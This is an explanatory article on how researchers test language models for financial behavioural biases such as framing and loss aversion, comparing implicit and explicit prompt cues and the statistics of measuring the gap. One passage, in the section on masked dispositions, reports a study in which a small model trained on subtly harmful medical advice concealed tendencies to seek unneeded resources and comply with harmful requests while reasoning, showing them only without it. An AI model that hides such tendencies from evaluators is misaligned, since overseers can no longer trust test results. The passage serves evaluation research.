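# Implicit and Explicit Prompt Cues in Tests of Behavioural Bias in Language Models Used for Financial Decisions

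## Behavioural bias in financial decisions and the meanings of implicit and explicit

A behavioural bias is a systematic departure from a stated standard of rational choice or belief. Economists and psychologists have documented many such biases in human investors, such as holding on to falling shares, copying each other's trades, and accepting or refusing the same offer depending on its wording. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text that people wrote. According to CFA Institute's *Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (2026), these models are becoming part of investment research, portfolio analysis, risk management and client service. Researchers therefore test them for investor biases. They write a prompt (the text that the model receives) asking for a financial decision, change one part of it, and see whether the decision changes.

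Researchers change the cue in these tests. An implicit cue works through wording, context or narrative, without any mention of the bias or the test. An explicit cue openly states a bias, an opinion, a test or an instruction, which are quite different things. The size of the measured bias can depend on which kind of cue the researcher used.

### One investment question in six versions

Suppose a client paid $10,000 for a bond and the issuer has since got into financial difficulty. An adviser asks a model whether the client should sell or hold.

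| Version | Wording of the prompt |
|---|---|
| Neutral | "The client paid 10,000 dollars. Selling today brings in 8,000. Holding for a year brings in 10,000 or 6,000, with equal probability. Sell or hold?" |
| Loss-worded | "The client paid 10,000 dollars. Selling today means a loss of 2,000. Holding for a year means a loss of 0 or 4,000, with equal probability. Sell or hold?" |
| Loss aversion hinted at | The neutral text, plus: "The client still brings up a small loss from years ago at every meeting." |
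| Loss aversion stated | The neutral text, plus: "The client is loss averse." |
| Test named | "This is an experiment on loss aversion," followed by the neutral text |
| Warning | The neutral text, plus: "Do not let loss aversion influence your answer." |

Selling and holding have the same expected value, 8,000 dollars, so a model could reasonably choose either. But selling under the neutral wording and holding under the loss wording would be unreasonable, because the two versions are paired prompts, which give the same decision-relevant facts and differ only in the cue.

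The two versions about the client's feelings are harder to interpret. An adviser has good reason to care how much a loss would upset a client, so a model that changes its answer after reading about loss aversion may simply be giving suitable advice. Naming the test and including the warning add no information about the bond or the client.

### Framing and the 1979 pair of gambles

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) splits rationality into preferences and beliefs. Rational preferences follow expected utility theory, in which a person assigns a utility to each possible outcome, weights it by its probability, and picks the option with the highest total. Rational beliefs follow Bayes' law, the rule of probability for how far new evidence should change a belief.

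A framing effect occurs when a decision changes depending on whether equivalent facts are worded as gains or as losses. It violates what Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, call description invariance, the requirement that equivalent formulations of a choice produce the same preferences. The classic demonstration comes from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper introducing prospect theory, their account of how people actually choose under risk. In one question, a person receives 1,000 on top of whatever they own, then chooses between an even chance of winning another 1,000 (A) and a certain gain of 500 (B). In the other, the person receives 2,000, then chooses between an even chance of losing 1,000 (C) and a certain loss of 500 (D).

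| Option | Received first | Then | Final payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | +1,000 or 0, even odds | 2,000 or 1,000, even odds |
| B | 1,000 | +500 | 1,500 |
| C | 2,000 | −1,000 or 0, even odds | 1,000 or 2,000, even odds |
| D | 2,000 | −500 | 1,500 |

A and C are the same gamble, and B and D are the same certain sum. Yet 84 percent of the people who answered the first question took the certain 500, while 69 percent of those who answered the second took the gamble. If W is a person's existing wealth and u is their utility function, choosing B over A means that u(W + 1,500) is larger than ½u(W + 1,000) + ½u(W + 2,000). Choosing C over D means that it is smaller, so no utility function satisfies both.

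Expected utility theory allows a cautious person to take the certain sum in both questions and a risk-seeking person to gamble in both; only switching between the two violates it. Bini and colleagues apply a stricter standard when they test language models with this pair of questions. They count an answer as rational only if the model takes the certain sum both times, and they classify consistent gambling as "other", which builds an assumption of risk aversion into the scoring.

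They also write that the same people answered both of the original questions, but Kahneman and Tversky asked each question of a separate group, of 70 and 68 people, so the evidence for the switch is a difference between groups. Bini and colleagues put both questions into one prompt and tell the model to treat them as separate. This is a somewhat different test, since a model given both versions could detect that they match. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, scores framing as the share choosing the sure gain minus the share choosing the sure loss, which suits either design. For the 1979 gambles this gives 0.84 − 0.31 = 0.53, close to the human baseline of about 0.50 that Bose uses.

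To explain why people switch, Kahneman and Tversky (1984) argue that people normally think of small outcomes as gains and losses, not as states of wealth. In prospect theory, each further dollar gained or lost also matters less than the one before. A certain 500 is therefore worth more than half as much as 1,000, which makes it attractive as a gain and unattractive as a loss.

### Loss aversion

Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. It is easily confused with the framing effect, but it does not affect the choice between C and D. Every outcome in that choice is a loss or zero, so doubling the weight on losses doubles the value of both options and does not change which one is preferred.

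Loss aversion shows up in mixed gambles. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) offer models a series of coin tosses that win 6 dollars on one side and lose a varying amount on the other. Their coefficient λ is the weight on losses relative to gains, so a λ of 1 means equal weights. A model that accepts a possible loss of 4 dollars but refuses a loss of 5 has a λ of 1.35, the average of 6/4 and 6/5. They treat anything above 1 as a bias because, for small stakes, losing a sum should matter exactly as much as gaining it. Their standard is expected value, which is narrower than expected utility. Under expected utility, a person who is merely risk-averse may also turn down a favourable bet. Tversky and Kahneman argue that the observed asymmetry is far too large for ordinary risk aversion to explain.

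Researchers disagree about how loss averse people are on average. Yechiam and Tarabeih cite three meta-analyses that put the loss-aversion coefficient λ at 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. The third, by Yechiam and a co-author, re-analyses the data from the first. Some papers on language models nonetheless define loss aversion using the high figure. For example, *Same Claim, Different Judgment* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes losses as feeling about twice as painful as equivalent gains feel good. Since the human average is disputed, a model with a λ near 1 may be no less human-like than one near 2.

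In the bond question, prospect theory's prediction depends on the client's reference point. If the client measures from the purchase price of 10,000 dollars, every outcome is a loss or zero, and the theory predicts holding. If the client measures from today's value of 8,000 dollars, holding is an even bet to win or lose 2,000, and a loss-averse client sells. A researcher who scores "hold" as the biased answer has assumed that the client measures from the purchase price.

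### Past costs, first numbers and other people's trades

The disposition effect is the tendency to sell winning investments too soon and keep losing ones too long. Odean (1998), in *Are investors reluctant to realize their losses?*, found it in the records of 10,000 accounts at a discount brokerage. Neither portfolio rebalancing nor the higher cost of trading low-priced shares seemed to explain it. Under expected utility theory, the purchase price should matter only through tax, which generally favours selling losers because realised losses reduce the tax bill. Ignatius (1999), in a digest of Odean's paper, reports that investors did stop preferring to sell their winners in December.

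The pattern is better established than its cause. Ben-David and Hirshleifer (2011), in *Are Investors Really Reluctant to Realize their Losses?*, found that over short holding periods investors were much more likely to sell big losers than small ones, with little sign of a jump in selling where a loss becomes a gain. If investors simply disliked realising losses, selling would jump there.

The sunk cost effect is the related tendency to continue a project because of unrecoverable money already spent. It violates the principle that only future costs and benefits should count. Bose measures it as a difference in how often the decision-maker continues, and takes about 35 percentage points as the human baseline.

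Anchoring and herding mainly concern beliefs. Anchoring is excessive reliance on an initial number, even an irrelevant one, as when last year's share price pulls an estimate of this year's value towards it. Under Bayes' law, a number should change an estimate only to the extent that it is informative. Some anchoring tests are therefore ambiguous. Bose points out that relying on the anchor may be rational when the quantity is invented and the anchor is the only figure given.

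Herding has the loosest connection to irrationality. In *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) define an investor as herding if they would have invested without knowing what others decided, but do not invest once they learn that others stayed out, or the reverse. Investors who all sell because interest rates rose are reacting to the same news rather than to each other, which Bikhchandani and Sharma call spurious herding.

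Even true herding can be consistent with Bayes' law. Suppose each investor has a private signal, good or bad, that is right slightly more often than not, and sees earlier investors' decisions but not their signals. If the first two invest, the third should invest even with a bad signal. The first decision reveals a good signal, which cancels the third investor's bad one, and the second investor probably had a good signal too. Every later investor is in the same position and should invest whatever their own signal, so their decisions don't reveal their private information. With signals that are right 55 percent of the time, the crowd settles on the wrong choice about 43 percent of the time, even though every investor has reasoned correctly. Herding is a bias only when investors give other people's choices more weight than the information in them justifies. A prompt that mentions what most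 fund managers are buying may therefore contain real evidence as well as social pressure.

### Four kinds of explicit cue, and a different usage

In some experiments the explicit cue is a bias or opinion written into the scenario. Liu and colleagues give models a description of an investor with a certain role and bias, then ask whether financial claims are true. The explicit variant states the bias, and the implicit variant conveys it through narrative cues or behaviour. The bias belongs to the investor in the description, as with the loss-averse client above. Tests of social bias make a similar contrast. For example, *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) compares explicit contexts with ones that indicate a demographic group only through associated characteristics.

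Other researchers make the test itself explicit. In the named condition, Bose tells the model, for example, that it is taking part in a study on anchoring bias. In the blind condition, Bose presents the identical task as a routine estimation exercise. The named prompt does not attribute a bias to anyone or tell the model how to answer, although Bose concedes that naming an effect may act as a disguised instruction.

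An open instruction is another kind of cue. Bini and colleagues tell models, before any question, to think of themselves as rational investors who decide by expected utility. Most people would still call this an explicit prompt, even though it names no particular bias or test.

Researchers can also ask the model about itself. Bini and colleagues have the model rate its confidence alongside each choice and report whether its reasoning was more intuitive or analytical. Researchers can also ask a direct question, such as "Are you loss averse?", without giving the model a choice to make. This sense of "explicit" is the closest to the one used in psychology, where explicit measures ask people for their attitudes and implicit measures infer them from behaviour.

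In the CFA Institute report, by contrast, implicit bias arises from a model's training data, architecture and training procedures, while explicit bias appears in the model's observable choices of data, sources and analytical steps within a workflow. Both terms describe the model and its output, not the prompt. An implicit cue, such as a bond question worded in terms of losses, could therefore reveal an explicit bias in the CFA Institute's sense. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) uses "bias" in another sense, to mean flaws in how researchers test financial models, such as look-ahead bias, where a test includes information that nobody had at the time.

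### Why results do not carry over

Each explicit cue gives the model different information. "The client is loss averse" describes the client, and a good adviser might act on it. "This is an experiment on loss aversion" reveals the asker's purpose. Bose notes that training data include detailed descriptions of the classic experiments and their expected results, so a model that is given the name of the test could reproduce the textbook answer even if it has no such tendency in ordinary use. A warning is an instruction, so a changed answer after it reflects compliance as well as any bias the model already had. A direct question produces a self-description, which leaves no sell-or-hold decision to compare.

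The published results differ. Bini and colleagues found that their rational-investor instruction made answers modestly more rational, while in the CFA Institute's own experiment, a definition of framing bias in the prompt did little to reduce it. Yechiam and Tarabeih found an increase in loss aversion. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had a λ of 1.09 with no paper in the prompt and 1.79 with the abstract of a meta-analysis that reports strong loss aversion. The increase occurred even though Yechiam and Tarabeih chose the meta-analysis as a paper that clearly presents loss aversion as a bias. With the abstract of a paper that found almost no loss aversion, λ was 1.04.

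GPT-4o apparently responded to the strength of loss aversion that the paper reported, and calling loss aversion a bias did not prevent this. Part of the increase may also have come from the prompt's instruction to answer using only the information provided. This evidence suggests that the effect of mentioning loss aversion in a prompt depends on how the prompt describes it and what the model is instructed to do.

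## Measuring the gap between two prompt conditions and what could explain it

It takes at least four prompts to test whether a model stops responding to gain and loss wording once the prompt mentions framing. The test compares the framing effect with and without that mention, and measuring the effect in each case requires one prompt with gain wording and one with loss wording.

### The two-by-two design

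Imagine a researcher who asks a model whether to buy a fund. The gain wording is "The fund made money in 60 of the past 100 months," and the loss wording is "The fund failed to make money in 40 of the past 100 months." The researcher runs each wording 100 times on its own, then 100 times with an extra sentence, "This is an experiment on framing effects." These are the (invented) results:

| | "Buy" with gain wording | "Buy" with loss wording | Effect |
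|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit cue (wording only) | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 20 points |
| Explicit cue (wording plus the sentence) | 95 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 5 points |

If p is the share of runs in which the model answers "buy", then:

effect under a cue = p(gain wording) − p(loss wording)

implicit-explicit gap = effect under implicit cue − effect under explicit cue = 20 − 5 = 15 points

For most other biases, such as anchoring, the researcher would compare a biasing wording with a neutral one. A positive gap means the biasing wording shifts decisions more when the prompt does not name the test. The gap can also be negative, as it was when Bose tested framing.

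The subtraction removes any effect that the extra sentence has equally on both wordings. This shared effect is large in the example, where the average share of "buy" answers rises from 60 to 92.5 percent. A researcher who tested only the gain wording would see a rise from 70 to 95 percent and could mistake it for a stronger framing effect, even though the framing effect shrank.

In some tests, the explicit cue replaces the implicit one instead of being added to it. Liu and colleagues, for instance, state an investor's bias in some prompts and convey it through narrative in others. If a researcher compares both descriptions with the same neutral one, the neutral results cancel out and the gap is the narrative result minus the stated result. The gap then depends on how strong a bias each description conveys. Comparing a vague anecdote with "the client is extremely loss averse" could produce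 a negative gap even if the model treats anecdotes and statements alike.

### Scales and ceilings

Besides percentage points, these effects can be expressed as changes in odds or log-odds. The odds of buying are the share of "buy" answers divided by the share of other answers, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Compared with the loss wording, the gain wording multiplies the odds by 2.33 under the implicit cue (from 1 to 2.33) and by 2.11 under the explicit cue (from 9 to 19). Another common measure, Cohen's d, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers.

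| Scale | Implicit effect | Explicit effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Cohen's d | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Log-odds | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 |

The gap is large in percentage points but almost disappears in log-odds, because of a ceiling effect. With the explicit sentence, the model already answers "buy" in 90 of 100 runs under the loss wording, so the gain wording can add at most 10 points. Log-odds account for this by giving more weight to changes near 0 and 100 percent. A rise from 50 to 70 percent is as large in log-odds as a rise from 90 to 95.5 percent, and the model in the example reached 95. The explicit sentence may therefore have left the model's sensitivity to wording almost unchanged, and only made it so inclined to buy that the gain wording could raise the percentage only slightly.

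The right scale depends on the question. A bank that wants to know how many recommendations would change needs percentage points. Someone asking whether wording affects the model equally strongly in both conditions might prefer log-odds, but that assumes that influences on the decision add up on the log-odds scale.

Some patterns do not depend on the choice of scale. If the explicit answers had been 65 and 60 percent, both would lie between the implicit answers of 70 and 50, and the implicit effect would be larger on any scale that keeps percentages in order. The implicit effect is also larger on every such scale when it is above zero and the explicit effect is at or below zero. But when both effects are positive and neither pair of answers lies inside the other, as in the example, some scale will reduce the gap to zero.

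Ceiling effects are common. *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in Large Language Model Instructions* (2026) notes that when models already comply almost perfectly with harmless instructions, compliance rates leave little room to detect an effect of framing. In Bose's blind condition, the model chose the sure option nearly every time under both wordings, so a modest sensitivity to framing could have gone undetected. Converting the rates to log-odds does not solve this problem, because log-odds are infinite at 100 percent. A better remedy is to adjust the facts, before adding any cue, until the model chooses each option about half the time.

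Other measures also depend on a choice of scale, but less visibly. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases with pairs of control and treatment prompts. Their metric takes the distance of the control and treatment answers from a reference value, then divides the difference between the two distances by the larger one. With a reference value of zero, a move from 10 to 20 percent scores 0.5, but a move from 80 to 90 percent scores only 0.11. The metric therefore shrinks effects near the top of the scale, whereas log-odds enlarge them.

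Cohen's d has a different weakness, because it divides the shift by the standard deviation of the answers. If loss wording lowers the share of savings people put into a fund by an average of 2 percentage points, and their answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, d is 0.1. If a model shifts by the same 2 points but its answers have a standard deviation of only 0.5, d is 4, even though the model is no more sensitive to wording than the people are. Bose observes that repeated samples from one model are far more homogeneous than any human sample. Strong models are especially uniform. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), models such as Qwen3 and o4-mini answered rephrased yes-or-no questions almost entirely one way, while Llama 3.1, a weaker model, was closer to an even split. An explicit cue that makes answers more uniform will therefore raise d even if the shift stays the same.

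### Standard errors and clustering

With 100 independent runs per prompt, each share has a sampling variance of p(1 − p)/100. The gap combines four shares, so the variances add up:

standard error = √[(0.21 + 0.25 + 0.0475 + 0.09) / 100] ≈ 0.077

The standard error of the gap is 7.7 percentage points, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0 to 30 points. The implicit effect, with a standard error of 6.8 points, is clearly above zero, while the explicit effect, with a standard error of 3.7 points, is not. The difference between the two effects is itself borderline, so these results are not enough to report that the model shows the bias under one cue and not under the other. In log-odds, the gap is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.64, so on that scale the data are compatible with a large gap in either direction.

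These figures are valid only if all runs are independent. Suppose the researcher instead wrote 20 versions of each of the four prompts and ran each one five times. Runs of the same version tend to give similar answers, so the fifth adds less information than the first. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variance in answers that comes from differences between versions. With m runs per version, clustering multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If ρ is 0.5, this factor is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The standard error is then multiplied by √3, which brings it to about 13.4 points, and the confidence interval runs from −11 to 41.

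Running the same versions more times barely helps. Even unlimited runs would lower the standard error only to 12.2 points, whereas running 100 versions once each would bring it back to 7.7. A correlation of 0.5 may also be too low. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured values between 0.59 and 0.95 for repeated runs on a coding benchmark. Coding problems differ from investment questions, but correlations in that range would put the standard error in the example between 14.2 and 16.9 points.

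*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula that does not require a single ρ for all clusters. As *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) writes it out, the squared standard error is the usual one plus

(1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where n is the number of answers, s̄ is their average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different answers i and j from the same cluster. If answers within clusters agree, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

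Researchers also have to decide what counts as a cluster. Ten paraphrases of a question about one bond all share that bond, and a model may respond unusually to it. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, writes six paraphrases of most questions but treats the question as the independent unit. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, resample whole scenarios, each with all its probability levels and model answers. Bose reports no clustered analysis, and each version of the framing task in that study uses a single scenario, so the intervals exclude uncertainty about how well the result would generalise to other scenarios.

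Using the same scenarios in all four cells usually makes the estimated gap more precise. The researcher can then calculate a gap for each scenario and divide the standard deviation of these gaps by the square root of the number of scenarios to get the standard error. This accounts for the clustering and cancels out each scenario's general attractiveness. In the example, 20 scenario-level gaps with a standard deviation of 40 points would give a standard error of 8.9 points instead of 13.4.

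### Why rewording can matter more than rerunning

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words and draws from them. Rerunning a prompt repeats the draw with the same probabilities, while rewording the prompt changes the probabilities. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the model takes the most probable word, so repeated runs are nearly identical, but a small change in wording can still flip the answer. If one wording gives "buy" a probability of 52 percent and another gives it 48 percent, the model could answer "buy" every time to the first and never to the second.

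Researchers can measure variation from random sampling and variation from wording separately. For each model and question, *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) calculates one standard deviation across 10 random seeds with the wording fixed, and another across 30 wordings at temperature 0.

Pagliaro's 2026 study *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, which introduced the Bias Strength Index, applied this kind of separation to behavioural biases. As Bose describes it, Pagliaro tested eight models for eleven biases with paired control and treatment prompts, and divided the uncertainty in each result into a statistical part and a part due to how the prompt was formulated. Formulation was the larger part for most biases, so many sizeable effects failed a conservative test across prompt variants even though they were significant in an analysis of individual trials. The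 test across variants is more relevant to claims about dispositions, because a disposition should also show up in wordings that nobody has tried.

Averaging over more wordings reduces this uncertainty only if the wordings all measure the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) requires prompt variants to keep the task, content, answer format and level of reasoning constant. It also separates random sources of error, such as wording, from fixed choices, such as the model, temperature and scoring method. Extra runs or wordings don't average out the effect of a fixed choice, so a researcher has to vary that choice and report how the result changes.

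A null test helps to show how large a gap the remaining noise can produce. Kaplan compares two independent samples from the same unchanged model, where the true difference is zero. Zhang and colleagues find substantially more disagreement between answers to gain and loss prompts than among repeated answers to one prompt. To test an implicit-explicit gap, a researcher could measure the gap between two sets of implicit prompts that differ only in incidental wording. If such gaps often reach 15 points, a 15-point gap between implicit and explicit cues is weak evidence that the type of cue matters.

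### Rival explanations and how to test them

Even a gap that survives these checks has several possible causes. Each predicts a different result if the researcher changes the experiment.

| Explanation | Change to the experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Artefact of format or wording | Swap the explicit sentence for an irrelevant one of equal length, or change the answer format | An irrelevant sentence produces the same gap, or the gap disappears in another format |
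| Reasonable inference from the wording | State that a random draw picked the wording | The framing effect shrinks although the prompt never mentions framing |
| Suppressed disposition | Keep the explicit sentence but switch off the model's step-by-step reasoning | The framing effect returns, including in unfamiliar scenarios |
| Compliance | Keep the topic but hint at the opposite behaviour | The answers follow the hint, even beyond the unbiased answer |
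| Recognition of a known test | Name the wrong experiment | The answers fit the named experiment and not the actual task |

The answers a test allows can affect the gap it measures. Zhang and colleagues let models answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and switching between gain and loss wording changed the answer in 32.4 percent of cases. But 98.1 percent of these changes were to or from "uncertain", and only 42 of 6,644 comparisons flipped between "yes" and "no". An explicit cue that made models answer "uncertain" less often could therefore remove most of the changes without affecting which option they favour. Refusals can also distort a gap, because if the explicit cue makes a model decline more often, the remaining answers come from a different selection of cases.

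### Information carried by frames

Some framing effects may be reasonable. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that a framing effect is irrational only if the frames are information equivalent as well as logically equivalent. Frames are information equivalent when a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which frame the speaker uses.

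The overview article *Framing Effects* gives the example of a research and development team. People are more likely to describe a team by its success rate when it is generally impressive than when it is generally incompetent, even if the record is the same. A listener who hears about successes can therefore infer that the speaker thinks well of the team.

Bayes' law gives the size of a justified effect. Suppose, for illustration, that advisers describe sound funds by their winning months 80 percent of the time and unsound funds 40 percent of the time, and that half of all funds are sound. The probability that the fund is sound is then 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or 67 percent, after the gain wording and 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or 25 percent, after the loss wording. A rational listener should therefore be far more willing to buy after the gain wording, even though the track record is the same.

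A language model learns from text by people who choose their words this way, so it could have learned to make the same inference. That offers an innocent explanation for the gap in the example. From "This is an experiment on framing effects", the model can infer that an experimenter chose the wording, not an adviser with a view of the fund. The wording then carries no information about the fund, so a rational listener should ignore it.

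Sher and McKenzie's evidence for this account concerns attribute framing, where the wording describes a single feature of one thing, such as a team's record. Their overview leaves open whether the account also applies to choices between a gamble and a sure thing, which include the 1979 gambles and the bond question. Fisher (2020), in *Meaning and framing*, notes that researchers usually take the extra information to be pragmatic, meaning that it comes from the choice of words rather than from what the words literally mean. If so, a statement that the wording was chosen at random should cancel that information.

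Experiments on people show both the inference and something like an implicit-explicit gap. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 597 adults read a report saying either that girls do just as well as boys at maths or that boys do just as well as girls. The first wording makes boys the standard of comparison. Participants then chose which group was naturally more skilled and identified the part of the report that had influenced them most.

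| Participants | Chose boys after "girls do as well as boys" | Chose boys after "boys do as well as girls" | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not cite the comparison | 77% | 35% | 42 points |
| Cited the comparison | 51% | 29% | 22 points |

The effects are 1.84 and 0.94 in log-odds, so this gap is substantial on both scales, unlike the invented one. Participants who were better at working out what such sentences imply were more likely to choose the group named second. This fits the information account better than the idea that careless reading causes framing effects.

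Noticing the comparison reduced the effect when the report invoked a stereotype, but not when the groups had no reputation for maths ability. Holmes and colleagues conclude that people can pick up an implied message and still reject it. However, some participants noticed the comparison on their own and others did not, so the study does not establish what would happen if an experimenter pointed out the wording to everyone.

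### Masked dispositions

Researchers are usually most interested in the explanation that the model has a bias and the explicit cue hides it. Philosophers have long debated cases of this kind. On the simplest account, an object has a disposition if it would behave in a certain way under certain conditions, so a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a well-known counterexample, a fragile glass wrapped in packing material. The packing masks the disposition without removing it, since the glass would not break if struck but seems as fragile as ever.

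Kaplan's experiments show a clear case of masking. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason step by step before answering, on medical advice, and varied the share of the advice that was subtly harmful. The tests measured tendencies such as seeking unneeded resources and complying with harmful requests. With reasoning switched on, a model trained on three-quarters harmful advice behaved no differently from one trained only on correct advice, and a change appeared only at 90 percent. With reasoning switched off, the same models behaved steadily worse as the harmful share rose, in line with measurements of their internal states.

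Kaplan's study gives better evidence for a hidden disposition than a gap between two prompts can, because Kaplan knew what had caused the change, could vary its strength, and had a second measure that did not depend on the answers. Better thinking was not the only reason the change was hidden, since meaningless text in place of the reasoning seemed to hide roughly half as much of it as real reasoning did. The study covers deliberately altered small models, not investor biases, but a similar approach would suit research on those biases.

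Philosophers disagree about whether the wrapped glass is disposed to break when struck. Some say it is disposed to break only when struck without packing. David Lewis favoured this kind of answer and proposed making the conditions more specific. In the example, the choice is between "the model has a framing bias, which naming the experiment masks" and "the model follows frames when nobody names the experiment". Both descriptions fit all four cells equally well, but the second is a narrower claim and specifies the prompts for which it holds.

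Specifying the conditions matters more for models than for glasses. A model's parameters are the same under every prompt, and a researcher who tries enough prompts can probably find one that produces almost any bias. If one prompt were enough to establish a masked disposition, nearly every model would have nearly every bias. To make a useful claim, researchers therefore need to state the range of prompts in advance and test a sample of them.

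### Compliance and recognition

Philosophers call the opposite of a mask a mimicker. In Lewis's example, a person who hates styrofoam tears apart a styrofoam dish whenever he hears someone strike it, so the dish breaks when struck even though it is not fragile. Similarly, a model can give biased answers for reasons other than a bias of its own.

Compliance is one such reason. GPT-4o became more loss averse after reading an abstract that reported strong loss aversion, and it may simply have been giving the answers the prompt seemed to call for. Compliance can also remove an effect, so it overlaps with suppression, since a model that follows a warning against loss aversion may be masking a real bias. The two differ when the model had no bias to begin with or when it overcorrects. Suppressing loss aversion should bring λ, the weight on losses relative to gains, down to about 1. If a warning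 pushes λ well below 1, so that the model starts accepting bets that lose money on average, the model is still following the warning after it has no loss aversion left to suppress.

Another possible explanation is that the model recognises a famous experiment and reproduces its published result. Bose tests for this by replacing the textbook scenario with invented content of the same structure. If the effect disappears, the model was probably recalling the original. If it persists, recall of the specific text is unlikely, but the model could still have learned a general script for how subjects in framing experiments behave. Bose proposes investigating this further by naming the wrong experiment, but has not yet run that test.

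A model may also recognise the 1979 gambles from the numbers alone. The implicit condition then already reveals the test, so adding an explicit label may change nothing. If so, the gap would be close to zero regardless of how the model behaves when it does not recognise the test.

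## Experiments that reword the same financial facts

The simplest implicit cue is a change in wording that doesn't change the facts. Zhang and colleagues built FrameBench-HPS, a set of 2,880 prompts, to measure how such a change affects a model's advice. The prompts come from 240 invented decisions, 60 each about finance, healthcare, education or careers, and legal or consumer disputes. In one finance scenario, the user is considering putting 8,000 dollars of their 20,000 in savings into a friend's startup. The gain prompt gives a 60 percent chance of a positive financial outcome, while the loss prompt gives a 40 percent chance that the investment will not lead to one. Both end by asking what the user should do.

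A third version, intended as neutral, gives the estimated probability of a positive outcome. Because this version also mentions only success, comparisons with it can't show whether gain wording makes models too bold or loss wording makes them too cautious. Each decision appears in all three versions at success probabilities of 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent. Seven models answered each prompt in a separate conversation at temperature 0. They had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and rate the risk of the action and their own confidence from 1 to 5.

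### How gain and loss wording changed the advice

The wording changed the recommendation in 32.4 percent of comparisons, almost always to or from "uncertain". These 2,153 changes went mostly in one direction:

| Change from gain to loss wording | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| "Uncertain" to "no" | 1,301 |
| "Yes" to "uncertain" | 681 |
| Other changes involving "uncertain" | 129 |
| Flips between "yes" and "no" | 42 |

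At least 92 percent of the changes therefore made the advice less favourable under loss wording. Random variation would have made it more favourable about as often as less favourable.

Loss wording also raised the risk ratings, but only by 0.285 points on average. A shift that small can change many recommendations only if the models' assessments are often close to the border between two answers. The shift was largest, at 0.535 points, when the chance of success was 20 percent, and fell to 0.109 at 80 percent. At 20 percent the models also reported more confidence under loss wording, which fits the common move from "uncertain" to a definite "no". Three human raters, who did not know which wording had produced each answer, judged the answers to loss wording more focused on risk and more directive.

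| Model | Recommendation changed | Yes-no flips | Rise in risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 1.98% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.47% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.21% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.21% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.43% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.00% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.11% | 0.12 |

GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, raises the average, which is about 27 percent without it. The ranking also depends on the measure. GPT-5 changed its recommendation more often than the older GPT-4.1-mini, but its risk ratings moved less. Zhang and colleagues do not separate the finance results from the other three domains, so the 32.4 percent figure combines investments with medical treatments and legal settlements. An investment-only figure could be higher or lower.

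### Repeated runs and a standard form for probabilities

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. To measure this noise, Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a conversational style and ran each prompt three times on three models. Answers to the same wording disagreed in 7.1 percent of comparisons, and answers to opposite wordings disagreed in 34.3 percent. Noise at that level would account for only about a fifth of the disagreement between opposite wordings.

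On average, recommendations changed about as often with the conversational templates (34.2 percent of cases) as with the original ones (36.8 percent), and the difference could be due to chance. Individual models varied more. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its recommendation in 32.6 percent of cases on the full benchmark but in only 14.1 percent of the conversational ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 22.8 to 32.0 percent. The smaller set of scenarios may explain part of this, but these shifts are still a reason not to treat the ranking in the table as stable.

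The researchers then restated the probabilities in one standard form, which gives the chances of both success and failure. The rate at which the recommendation changed fell from 34.2 to 6.7 percent, close to the 7.1 percent for repeated runs. This drop is weaker evidence about models than it looks, because the standard form makes the gain and loss prompts identical, so any difference between the answers is noise. A company could use this method to give its customers more consistent advice, but the model remains as sensitive to wording as before.

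### A bond rating and a year-old share price

In their January 2026 paper, *Artificially Biased Intelligence*, Keshavarz, Seagraves and Sirmans tested many more models, 48 in all, and only on investment questions. They tested for 11 biases by comparing answers to a biased and a neutral version of each question. Summaries of the paper differ on the number of questions. Schmitt (2026) gives 25 in an Auburn University news report, *Testing how AI makes investment-related decisions*. LeCompte gives 25 pairs for each bias, or 275 pairs in total, in *AIs Only Human?*, a summary for investors.

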